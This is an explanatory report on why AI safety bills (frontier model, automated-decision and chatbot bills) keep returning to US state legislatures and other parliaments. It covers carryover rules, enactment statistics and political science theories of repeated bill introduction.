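# Why AI safety bills keep returning to legislatures

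## What counts as an AI safety bill, and in what ways can one return?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law meant to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Legislators have filed a great many since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of them in US state legislatures. State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI-related bills of all kinds in 2024, according to a Brookings commentary, *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Most bills on any subject fail, but those on AI often come back. The author may file the text again a year later, a legislator in another state may borrow it, or a veto may lead to a narrower version. Even after a bill passes, the subject can return when legislators amend the new law.

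### Three kinds of bill

The term "AI safety bill" has no settled legal meaning. In its broad sense it covers frontier model bills, automated-decision bills and chatbot bills.

A frontier model bill places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, usually to prevent catastrophic harm. The best-known example, California's SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to certify to the state that they had a written safety and security protocol and could promptly shut a model down. SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a review for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, records critics' main objection, that computing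 power is a poor measure of risk and that such bills focus on speculative dangers while biased algorithms do documented harm.

Automated-decision bills regulate AI used in decisions about people. Rice and colleagues found them to be the most common framework among the state bills of 2023 and 2024. The bills usually call these decisions "consequential decisions", a term that almost always covers education, jobs, housing, lending, essential government services, healthcare, insurance and legal services. They usually aim to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified treatment that disfavours people because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. They place separate duties on the developer who builds a system and the deployer who uses it, such as an employer screening applicants.

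Two drafting questions cause most of the disagreement. The first is how large a part the AI must play in a decision before the law applies. A bill might require the AI only to "facilitate" the decision, to be a "substantial factor" in it, or to be the "controlling factor". Industry groups say the lowest threshold would cover calculators and spreadsheets. Civil rights groups say the highest would let a company avoid the law by having an employee approve the machine's output without scrutiny. According to Rice and colleagues, neither side supports the middle option. The second question is whether to ban discriminatory tools outright or to impose a duty of reasonable care, which lets a company defend itself by showing that it took sensible precautions. A legislator who reintroduces a failed bill can change either provision and leave the rest of the text alone.

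Chatbot bills regulate conversational AI, often to protect minors or users at risk of self-harm. Earlier laws required only honesty about whether people were dealing with a machine. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, and Utah's SB 149, from 2024, requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI. In September 2024, Rice and colleagues had no separate heading for chatbots and listed the Utah law under generative AI.

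A broad definition of "AI safety bill", which includes civil rights and consumer protection bills as well as frontier model bills, is more useful for following legislation over several years because these kinds of bills share much of their political history. Brookings treats the vetoes of SB 1047 and of a Virginia automated-decision bill as evidence of one problem, the difficulty of passing broad AI legislation, and SB 1047's statement of purpose referred to AI that is "safe, equitable, and sustainable". Some people reserve "safety" for frontier model bills, and they have a reason to, since a model that could help someone build a weapon and a hiring tool that marks down older applicants call for different remedies.

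### From filing to the governor's desk

A state bill begins when a legislator, called its author, files it. The chamber refers it to a committee, which may hold a hearing and vote on whether to send it to the full membership. If the chamber passes the bill, the second chamber repeats these steps (Nebraska has only one chamber). If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee tries to agree on a single text, and the result goes to the governor.

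Outright defeat is rare. Most bills "gradually peter out", according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Many never get a committee hearing. Colorado Senate Republicans' *Are there Too Many Bills?* explains that in most state chambers at least one legislator, such as the Speaker, can decide whether a bill moves forward. A bill with majority support can therefore die because nobody with the power to call a vote does so. Colorado is an exception. In 1988 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires committees to consider every bill on its merits and vote on it. The amendment is nicknamed GAVEL, for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator" (King, 2026, *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*, a memorandum by the legislature's nonpartisan staff).

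Many more bills die because they miss a deadline. In *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting*, Erickson (2018), the process expert of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), told Minnesota legislators that more than three quarters of chambers set deadlines for stages of the process. About half require a bill to pass its first house by a fixed date, called the crossover deadline. A bill that misses it is usually finished for the year, though MultiState describes some ways around this. Iowa legislators move stalled bills into tax and spending committees, where the deadlines do not apply. Washington exempts bills that its legislature certifies as necessary to implement the budget. In other states, a dead bill's author may persuade colleagues to add its contents to a bill still under consideration.

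Even late in the process, a bill's chances can be poor. *Bills That Die One Year Rarely Pass the Next* (Fukumoto, 2023) reports that 421 bills went into conference in Hawaii in 2023 and 218 came out. When a legislature adjourns *sine die*, without naming a day to return, unfinished bills usually die, and MultiState notes that their sponsors must start the process again.

A governor can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. In most states, doing nothing lets the bill become law. In eleven, the governor can kill a bill by leaving it unsigned after the legislature adjourns, which is called a pocket veto. Legislators can override an ordinary veto, but they may have to reconvene first. Louisiana, South Dakota, Vermont and Virginia hold automatic sessions for this purpose. If the governor vetoes a bill after adjournment, at least a third of states let legislators take it up in the next regular session,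 while Idaho allows no override. When legislators can't override a veto, their remaining option is to introduce a new bill, as in California, where SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047.

### Sessions, carryover and limits on filing

How soon a legislator can reintroduce a failed bill depends on the state. According to Ballotpedia's *State legislative sessions*, 46 legislatures meet every year, while those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. A Texas bill that failed in 2025 therefore could not return in a regular session until 2027. Sessions also vary in length. New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days, Colorado's may last 120, and Pennsylvania's legislature sits for most of the year.

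Carryover is the rule that lets an unfinished bill continue into the second year of a two-year session without being filed again. The rows of MultiState's 2026 calendar show carryover in 27 states, although the summary above them gives 23. In 25 of the 27, bills carried over from 2025 into 2026; New Jersey and Virginia run on the opposite cycle and carry bills from 2026 into 2027. The rule is meant to save work. *Bills and Bill Processing*, a 1990s survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, explains that staff need not redraft the bills, which often keep their place in committee or on the floor.

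California carries over a bill from the first year only if it passes the house where it began by January 31 of the second, under a constitutional provision quoted in *The Return of Carryover Bills* (Micheli, 2022). Fukumoto, a former member of the Hawaii House, wrote that legislators console disappointed advocates with the prospect of next year, but that only a handful of the carried-over bills ever pass. That is one insider's judgement of one state, but it fits the way most bills stall, which is that a committee chair declines to call a vote. The same person is often still chair in the second year.

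Colorado and Connecticut, both prominent in the history of automated-decision bills, do not carry bills over from one year to the next. A legislator there who wants to continue must file a new bill each year, while one in California may be able to keep working on the old bill. Equally persistent legislators will therefore file more new bills in Connecticut than in California, and a count of new filings alone will miss the bills that carry over.

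Some chambers also limit how many bills each member may introduce. Colorado allows five a session, with exemptions for appropriations and for bills from certain committees, so reintroducing an AI bill ordinarily uses one of the member's five. California's limits are much higher. In December 2024 both houses lowered them to 35 bills per member for each two-year session, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate (Micheli, 2024, *Thank you, Speaker Rivas and Pro Tem McGuire*). Assembly members had averaged 39 in the previous session, so the new limit forces some of them to choose among bills. Erickson estimated that about 20 of 99 chambers have used such limits; in the others, refiling a bill doesn't count against a quota.

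A few chambers go further and bar the return of a measure they have already rejected. The Ohio House does not allow a member to reintroduce a defeated House bill during the same two-year General Assembly. North Carolina's House rule, as Erickson quoted it in 2018, covered any later measure containing the defeated bill's principal provisions, unless two thirds of the members present voted to take it up. These bars have limited effect because they apply only to bills that a chamber has actively turned down or set aside, and most bills die in other ways. The bars also last only until the next legislature.

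### How Congress and two parliaments end a session

Each US Congress lasts two years and holds one session a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016), bills keep their status between sessions and die only when the last session adjourns for good. Every federal bill therefore has something like automatic carryover until the Congress ends. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service describes successful overrides as rare.

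In Britain, any bill that has not received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, falls at the end of the session unless the government carries it over. UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session* explains that in the House of Commons a minister proposes a carry-over motion, and the bill resumes in the next session at the stage it had reached. A bill can be carried over only once, and it then has 12 months from its first reading unless the House extends the time. The House of Lords has a looser practice for certain government bills that start there, but seldom uses it, according to the UK government's *Carrying Over Bills* (2024). An ordinary member's bill on AI cannot be carried over and must begin again. A general election ends unfinished government bills as well.

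Canada does nearly the reverse. When the government ends a session by proroguing Parliament, its own unfinished bills die and must usually start again, but private members' bills that began in the House of Commons continue from the stage they had reached, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Effects of Prorogation on Private Members' Business*. An election ends all unfinished bills. The government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated AI in commercial activity, was part of the larger Bill C-27. That bill died when prorogation ended the session on January 6, 2025, and the election on April 28 would have ended it anyway, according to Wagner (2025), a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG. The same prorogation ended a bill on online harms, which was itself a second attempt after an earlier bill died in 2021, according to *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025),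 an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

### The five forms of return

A bill can return through carryover or in four other ways. The federal, California and Colorado examples below come from Rice and colleagues, and the Texas and Utah examples come from Brookings.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | An unfinished bill continues into the second year of a session without a new filing | The federal Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 stayed before Congress through 2024 |
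| Reintroduction | A legislator files the same or nearly the same text after an earlier version has died | California's AB 2930 (2024) at first kept the broad ban on discriminatory decision tools from AB 331 (2023) |
| Successor bill | A legislator, usually the same one, files a new bill with the same aim and changed content | Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione followed his 2024 bill on high-risk AI with a version centred on government agencies |
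| Copy in another state | A legislator elsewhere takes over the text or its main provisions | Colorado's 2024 AI Act took the term "substantial factor" from Connecticut's SB 2 |
| Amendment of an enacted law | A later bill changes a law already on the books | Two Utah bills of 2025 extended the state's 2024 AI act to 2027 and narrowed its disclosure rule |

Some cases are hard to classify. AB 2930 started out close to AB 331, but by August 2024 its ban applied only where an impact assessment had found a reasonable risk of discrimination, so the later text looks more like a successor. Capriglione filed his rewritten bill in March 2025, while the session was still under way, without waiting for the original to be defeated.

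Four signs help link one bill to another: the author, the aim, the definitions and shared text. Within one legislature, the author is the easiest to check, and it is rarely a coincidence when the same member files another bill on the same subject. Between states, the author doesn't help, and a shared aim is weak evidence because so many bills aim to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

A shared definition is good evidence that two bills are related only if the definition is unusual. Nearly all drafters borrow the definition of artificial intelligence written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from European data protection law, and "high-risk artificial intelligence system" appeared in at least seven state proposals in 2024 alone. "Substantial factor" is better evidence, because Connecticut's SB 2 introduced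 it that year and Colorado's act adopted it soon afterwards.

Longer passages of identical wording are even stronger evidence that two bills are connected. The Connecticut bill and the Colorado act both provide that nothing in them "preempts or otherwise affects any right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense" available under existing law. They also share a duty of reasonable care, a presumption in favour of companies that complete the required paperwork, and a defence for those that find and fix their own violations. Chance cannot plausibly explain all of these similarities. But shared wording does not show who wrote it, since two legislators may have worked from the same outside draft or sat in the same working group. Comparing a bill with only the final text of another could also miss a connection, because legislators in other states relied on early versions of AB 331 and AB 2930 that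 California later amended.

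## How many AI bills become law, and how many are second attempts?

On the broadest count, about one in eight of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law. No public dataset appears to record how many were second attempts. In one 2025 sample, 20 bills affecting private companies passed both chambers, and at least four of them were returns of some kind.

### Annual counts

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* has the most complete series. It reports that state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Ninety-nine became law in 2024 and 145 in 2025, so the enactment rate fell from about 16% to 12%, although the number of new laws rose by almost half. MultiState estimates that under 15% of state bills on all subjects become law, so AI bills are not unusually likely to fail.

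The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counts fewer bills. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, in *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, tabulated its annual lists and found 132 bills in 2023 and 470 in 2024. For 2025, an NCSL official gave round figures of 1,000 bills introduced and 100 enacted (PYMNTS, 2025). The Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 laws from nearly 600 bills by late October of that year. Figures for laws passed in 2023 are less complete. IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024) reports only that 18 states and Puerto Rico enacted AI laws or adopted resolutions.

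Figures for 2026 are partial. NCSL's tracker showed over 800 bills by March 20, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) put the number of bills above 1,500 as most sessions were ending. By July 1, 109 AI laws had been enacted, slightly fewer than the 121 a year earlier, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. California has since added several, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a statement from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

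| Year | Who counted | Introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MultiState | Under 200 | – |
| 2023 | NCSL, tabulated by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 132 | – |
| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 |
| 2024 | NCSL, tabulated by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 470 | – |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 145 |
| 2025 | NCSL, reported by PYMNTS | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| 2025 | Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 by late October |
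| 2026 | Engine | More than 1,500 | – |
| 2026 | Brennen | – | 109 by July 1 |

Brennen's 109 laws and Engine's 1,500 bills come from different lists, and several legislatures were still sitting on July 1, so dividing the laws by the bills would not give a reliable passage rate.

### Why the totals differ

The largest differences between counts come from how each source defines an AI bill. In 2024, more than 650 state bills referred to AI, but only about 250 dealt with it substantively, according to LexisNexis' *Fight Over California Bill Shows How Tricky Regulating AI Becoming* (2024). MultiState's definition includes bills on self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items. Counts differ widely even on a single topic. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts 83 healthcare bills for 2025, while Colorado Legislative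 Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health* (2026) counts 168, using NCSL data.

Companion bills also inflate the count. Allies file these matching bills in both chambers so that each can start work at once. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier model bill, was A 6453 in the Assembly and S 6953 in the Senate. A tracker that lists both numbers records two introductions, but at most one law can result. Paired filings may partly explain New York's low success rate in Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's data, where 3 of its 128 measures succeeded between 2019 and 2024, compared with 8 of 9 in Utah.

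Some trackers include bills carried over from the year before, so adding their annual totals together counts some bills twice. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines bills carried over from 2024 with new ones. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites at least 240 new bills by February 1, 2026, in addition to those carried over.

Counting resolutions alongside bills raises the apparent success rate. Legislatures typically use resolutions to express an opinion or set up a study, and pass them far more easily than bills. *How Predictable is Your State* (2018), an analysis of 1.3 million state measures, reports that 36% of bills reached floor action, against 76% of resolutions. In Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's data, legislatures enacted 127 of 888 measures, or 14%. Including the 15 that they "adopted" brings the figure to 16%. NCSL's *Legislatures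 Focused on AI in 2024* (2024) also combines enacted and adopted measures when it reports that 31 states acted that year.

Bill counts also depend on when they were made. Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024), published on October 15, reported that the software trade group BSA had counted at least 407 bills for 2024. A week later, BSA (2024) put the number at almost 700. The lower count probably dates from earlier in the year. MultiState's 2025 figures also grew, from the 136 laws and 1,136 bills that the Institute for Family Studies (2026) quoted, though the share of bills that became law stayed at 12%.

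### Which bills pass

The total number of AI laws can overstate how many regulate AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts 144 of that year's AI laws by what they require. Only 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Of the rest, 67 concern deepfakes, 27 impose no mandates and 22 bind only government bodies.

By MultiState's count, 68 of 301 deepfake bills passed, about twice the overall rate. Without them, the 2025 enactment rate drops to between 8% and 9%.

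The best source on bills that affect industry is *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum study by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025). It tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. It excluded changes to criminal law, bills that mention AI only in passing, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. It found that about 9% of the 210 were enacted.

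The 9% represents 20 of the 210 tracked bills that had passed both chambers. Governors had signed 11 of them and had yet to decide on the other nine. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, later vetoed at least one of the nine, the chatbot bill AB 1064. The 20 exclude laws that deal solely with government use of AI, although the 210 include such bills. According to the supplement by Gluck and colleagues, 76% of the tracked bills, or about 160, set obligations on industry, and the 20 bills are 12.5% of that smaller group.

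The supplement also assigns each bill one or more themes. The last column below shows how often each theme appears in the supplement's list of the 20.

| Theme | Share of industry bills | Published enactment rate | Appearances among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses, such as health, hiring and high-risk decisions | 42% | 15% | 9 |
| Particular technologies, such as chatbots and frontier models | 29% | 24% | 10 |
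| Liability and accountability, such as safety protocols and legal defences | 24% | 26% | 7 |

All three rates exceed 9% because they leave out government bills and because a bill can count under several themes, as Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, does under all three. The published rates imply somewhat more successes than the list contains, so the difference between 24% and 26% means little. Bills about particular uses did worst on either measure.

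Broad automated-decision bills, which made up 11% of the 210 bills, did even worse. Five advanced beyond one chamber, 19 never got past introduction, and none became a new standalone law. The year before, Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) counted 20 automated-decision bills, two of which became law, in Colorado and Illinois.

Narrowing a bill to one industry did not necessarily help it pass. By mid-2025, none of the 51 bills introduced on using AI to set rents had become law, according to MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures*. One of 43 employment bills had passed, and it removed a requirement for impact assessments from an existing New York law.

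Party control also influences the rate. Democrats sponsored three quarters of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, but Republicans sponsored about 41% of those enacted, counting laws on government use. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found a similar pattern for 2019 to 2024, when Republican-controlled legislatures produced 26% of the proposals and 41% of the approvals. Republican bills in the 2025 sample dealt more often with government use and liability protections, so the gap may be due as much to the bills' content as to party discipline.

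*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that gives a better idea of how bills fail. The researchers collected 43 legislative documents from 2022 to the start of 2025 on labelling or tracing AI-generated content. They searched existing trackers for words such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes", and two researchers checked the results for relevance. Seven of the 43 became law: six of 32 state measures, the European Union's AI Act, and none of ten federal bills. The researchers label the other 36 "rejected", but most died only because a legislative session ended. One exception was a Louisiana bill that the governor vetoed over free speech concerns and the need for further study.

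The sample is small and includes election and deepfake measures, so its 19% state-level success rate is not a reliable estimate for AI bills in general. How the bills fail is more informative, because when a bill runs out of time, its author can file it again without having lost a vote on it.

### The missing record of second attempts

Trackers usually organise bills by year, state and topic. A refiled bill gets a new number, so it looks like a new proposal. Following one state for several years is not enough by itself to identify refiled bills. The data behind CAID (2026) cover 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026. Thirty-eight are mainly about AI, and 13 of those became law, but the published totals do not separate first attempts from later ones.

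By a rough count, at least four of the 20 bills on the supplement's list return to earlier legislation. Two are successors to earlier bills (California's SB 53 and Capriglione's HB 149 in Texas), and two amend AI laws from 2024 (Utah's SB 226 and California's AB 853). The true number is probably higher, since a less famous bill can have a failed predecessor that nobody has written about.

A proper dataset would apply one definition of an AI bill to every session since about 2019. Researchers would collect each bill's original and final text. They would merge companion bills into one record and mark carried-over bills as continuing, so neither inflated the count. Software could then compare each new bill with all earlier ones and flag likely matches by author, definitions and shared text.

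People would have to judge the flagged pairs, since some returns are hard to classify. Fábrega and colleagues had two researchers classify an initial sample of documents, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, so people can classify legislative texts fairly consistently. Collecting the texts is manageable too. *How Predictable is Your State* covers an average of ten sessions per state.

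Each record would need the attempt number and the furthest stage the bill reached. Researchers could then calculate what share of all failed bills return and what share of refiled bills pass. They would need to treat bills from the latest session separately because the sponsors have not yet had a chance to try again.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose a bill has a 9% chance of becoming law each session, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of failing once is 0.91. The chance of failing three times is 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.75. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is therefore

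1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

On the same assumptions, it would take eight attempts to reach better than even odds.

Attempts to pass the same bill are not independent, because the same chair may still run the committee and the same companies may still oppose the bill. Failure is also evidence that a bill was weak to begin with. In an invented example, one bill in ten has strong support and a 72% chance of passing each session, while the other nine each have a 2% chance. The average chance is still 9%, but only about 15% of the bills would have passed after three attempts. A bill that failed the first time would have about a 4% chance of passing on the second.

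Experience can also raise the odds. A bill's author may drop an unpopular provision, win over an opponent or learn from a veto message what the governor would sign. If the chance of becoming law rose from 9% to 15% and then 25%, the overall chance across three attempts would be about 42%. Outside events, including federal pressure on states, can also change the odds for many bills at once. Fukumoto's remark about carried-over bills in Hawaii fits the pessimistic example, but a rewritten bill may do better.

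The 9% rate is also the wrong starting point for some bills. Some legislators file a bill mainly to take a position, while others spend months negotiating over it. How far a bill gets partly indicates which kind it is. In MultiState's mid-2025 figures for insurance, 11 of 65 bills had left their first chamber, and five of those 11 had become law or passed both chambers. The success rate to that point was 8% for all the bills but 45% for the 11. SB 1047 had passed both chambers before its veto, so its successor began with far more proven support than an average AI bill.

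However, a serious bill can be harder to pass if it places costly duties on many companies, because it attracts opposition that a study committee or a deepfake ban does not. Gluck and colleagues found that about 30% of the bills on an NCSL list for 2025 set obligations on industry. If the same share held for MultiState's 1,208 bills, roughly 360 would have set such obligations, and the 28 laws MultiState counted with private-sector mandates would be about 8% of them. A realistic forecast for a returning bill would start with bills that imposed similar duties and got equally far in the same legislature, but for most AI subjects there have been only a handful.

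## Why do legislators reintroduce bills that have failed?

Reintroducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and the bill can be useful to them even if it never passes. Most bills also fail without a vote, so the legislator can still argue that nobody has rejected the idea. These reasons apply to bills on any subject. They explain well why AI bills return, but explain less well why a few eventually become law, which usually also requires a change in public concern or political control.

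### The cost of filing again

The hard work on a bill comes before its first introduction. Staff consult experts, study earlier proposals and negotiate wording with interest groups, and then the legislature's lawyers draft the statutory language. González-Aller (2018) points out in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, a dissertation on the US House of Representatives, that most of this work can be reused at the next attempt. As a congressional fellow in 2013, González-Aller helped to refile a bill giving financial protection to survivors of domestic abuse. The office converted the previous version into a word-processing file and sent it to the drafting lawyers, who suggested new section titles but otherwise left the bill without major changes.

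A reintroduced bill also already has allies. One House aide told González-Aller that when a refiled bill has little chance of passing, the office emails everyone who cosponsored it last time (formally added their name to a colleague's bill). The aide's boss recruits supporters in person only for bills that might advance.

If the effort of refiling were all that mattered, the same legislators would reintroduce AI bills often, with few changes, whatever the bills' chances of passing. They would do so less often where each member can introduce only a few bills, as in Colorado. AI bills may take slightly more work to refile than most, since a definition written for one generation of systems can fail to cover the next.

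### What an author gains from a stalled bill

Legislators can use a bill to show voters and interest groups where they stand, and to establish themselves as the people to consult on a subject. One member of Congress told González-Aller that some bills serve only to keep an issue on the member's agenda: "Those ones you introduce and you're done." Senator Elizabeth Warren gave a more hopeful reason in 2015, when she reintroduced a bill on work schedules while in the minority. She said that some bills take one try and others take four or six.

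Reintroducing a bill sometimes gets it a hearing. Between 1979 and 1987, Representative Samuel Stratton filed a bill in four Congresses to give federal candidates free broadcasting time. A subcommittee held a hearing on the last version, but the bill went no further. The Health Equity and Accountability Act, on racial disparities in health, had failed in committee so consistently that González-Aller interviewed members, staff and policy experts about why its supporters kept filing it. The supporters wanted it to become law, but they also had other purposes.

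A sponsor's motive is easier to infer from what they do after filing a bill than from the filing itself, because a bill meant to pass and a bill meant to make a point look the same at first. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political position of 1,007 bills from five Congresses, using cosponsorships, votes and the public stances of interest groups. They found that moderate bills advanced further than partisan ones, and that the most effective lawmakers proposed policies close to the middle of the chamber even when they would have preferred something else. A sponsor who gives up favoured provisions between attempts is therefore probably trying to pass a law, while one who refiles an ambitious bill unchanged may be content with the publicity or may be waiting for a friendlier legislature.

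### Following proposals over several Congresses

Famous examples can make persistence seem more common than it is, because few people write about bills that their sponsors dropped. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, tried to correct for this by drawing a stratified random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–90. They defined a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills, which might span several Congresses. They traced each proposal through bill summaries from its first appearance until it became law or disappeared, and measured its support by counting sponsors and cosponsors. Most proposals were on the agenda for only a short time.

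Burstein's later book, *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), reports that 11 of the 433 bills introduced on the first day of the same Congress (2.5%) became law, compared with 650 of about 9,250 (7%) over the full two years. Many first-day bills are probably reintroductions, since unfinished bills die when the previous Congress ends, but some are bills that party leaders file to advertise their priorities.

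González-Aller used far more data, covering House bills from 1979 to 2015. The study counted a bill as recycled if the same member had already introduced one with the same title, apart from the year. Recycled bills were less likely to leave committee, pass the House or become law. In the model covering all bills, each additional introduction was associated with about 21% lower odds of becoming law, after controlling for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts. On that estimate, a bill with a 4% chance the first time would have about a 2% chance the fourth time.

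The strongest proposals tend to pass early and drop out of the data, so the decline does not show that refiling harms a bill. The method also misses some reintroductions. The domestic abuse bill had five titles in 17 years, so it counts as five proposals, and the count restarts at one when a new sponsor takes over a bill.

The study also found that, after a first introduction, bills from members further from the political centre of the House were more likely to return, while those from committee chairs and long-serving members were less likely to. Repetition was common in civil rights, labour, health and social welfare, and rare in defence, energy and public lands. Few bills pass in the subjects with the most repetition.

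A more recent preprint, *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), examines which failed bills return by matching the text, rather than the titles, of House bills from 2003 to 2023. Members were more likely to refile bills that had many cosponsors, especially if the supporters had signed on early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also made a return more likely. This is compatible with González-Aller's finding that bills prominent enough for the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, were less likely to be repeated, because that comparison included bills that had passed. Prominent bills passed more often, and bills that passed had no reason to return. Among bills that fail, attention can still encourage the author to try again.

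This research predicts that legislators will quickly abandon most failed AI bills. The bills they reintroduce should have more cosponsors and press coverage than the rest. Bills on algorithmic discrimination resemble civil rights and employment bills, so they should return more often than bills on military AI. A bill reintroduced repeatedly with few changes should have a below-average chance of passing each time.

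### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why a proposal can stall for years and then advance quickly. He described three "streams" that run largely independently, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out possible solutions. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the three come together during a brief "policy window", often with the help of a policy entrepreneur, someone who has been promoting a solution and is ready to use the opportunity.

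On this account, a legislator who refiles a failed bill is keeping a solution ready for an opportunity to pass it, which may come from an unrelated issue. The campaign to make American insurers cover mental illness on the same terms as other conditions is an example. As González-Aller recounts, members of Congress introduced more than 20 bills on the subject between 1996 and 2008. By March 2008 each chamber had passed its own version, but a compromise stalled that summer. Then, on September 29, the House voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial industry. Congressional leaders needed a popular bill to help the rescue pass, and 51 House members who had voted against it had cosponsored the mental health bill. The leaders combined the two, and Congress passed them together.

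Kingdon's theory is about how issues reach the agenda, but many issues that get there never become law. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe a later extension that adds a second step, in which political leaders build a majority through concessions and package deals. They also say that parties matter more in parliamentary systems than in the United States, both in shaping proposals and in deciding what passes.

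For AI bills, Kingdon's theory predicts long periods without progress followed by sudden movement. The timing should depend more on elections, shocks and bargains than on how many times the bill's author has tried, and a bill that passes will often have changed since it was first introduced. The theory's weakness is that it can be made to fit almost any outcome, because an analyst can always find a window when a bill passes and a stream that was not ready when it fails. Signé notes this criticism, along with attempts to answer it by specifying measurable conditions in advance, such as whether the governing party "owns" the issue and how much organised opposition a proposal faces.

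### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Kingdon's windows close quickly, and the economist Anthony Downs had earlier suggested one reason. In Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), public interest in a domestic problem passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event or some other trigger alarms people, who are confident that it can be solved.
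3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them, or some powerful group, benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long period of lower attention, with occasional revivals.

Agencies and programmes created during the second stage usually survive into the fifth. Downs therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

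Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, recording when the government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the peak in public concern. In five areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. Agencies differ from bills, but the equivalent for AI would be that new proposals fall after a peak but stay above their early-2020s level, while legislators spend more of their time amending laws already passed.

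Annual counts of state AI bills show that the fall has not yet come. Downs's theory may also apply better to some AI issues than to others. It mainly covers problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. A biased hiring tool fits that description well, but catastrophic risk from advanced AI does not, because the harm would fall on everyone and the subject is dramatic enough to hold news editors' attention.

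### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The longest-running federal example in the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, predates the public alarm about AI. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and privacy risks. Wyden and Clarke have led a version in every Congress since.

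| Version | House majority | Senate majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Democratic | Republican |
| 2022 | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2023 | Republican | Democratic |
| 2025 | Republican | Republican |

None of the first three versions got out of committee. Wyden filed the fourth in June 2025, and Clarke filed it that September. It expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

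The 2022 version rewrote the definitions, added a requirement that companies report summaries of their assessments to the commission, and proposed a public database and more staff for the agency. The 2023 and 2025 texts kept that structure. By González-Aller's test, Clarke's four bills are a single recycled proposal because their titles differ only in the year. In this report's terms, the 2022 bill was a successor and the later two were closer to reintroductions.

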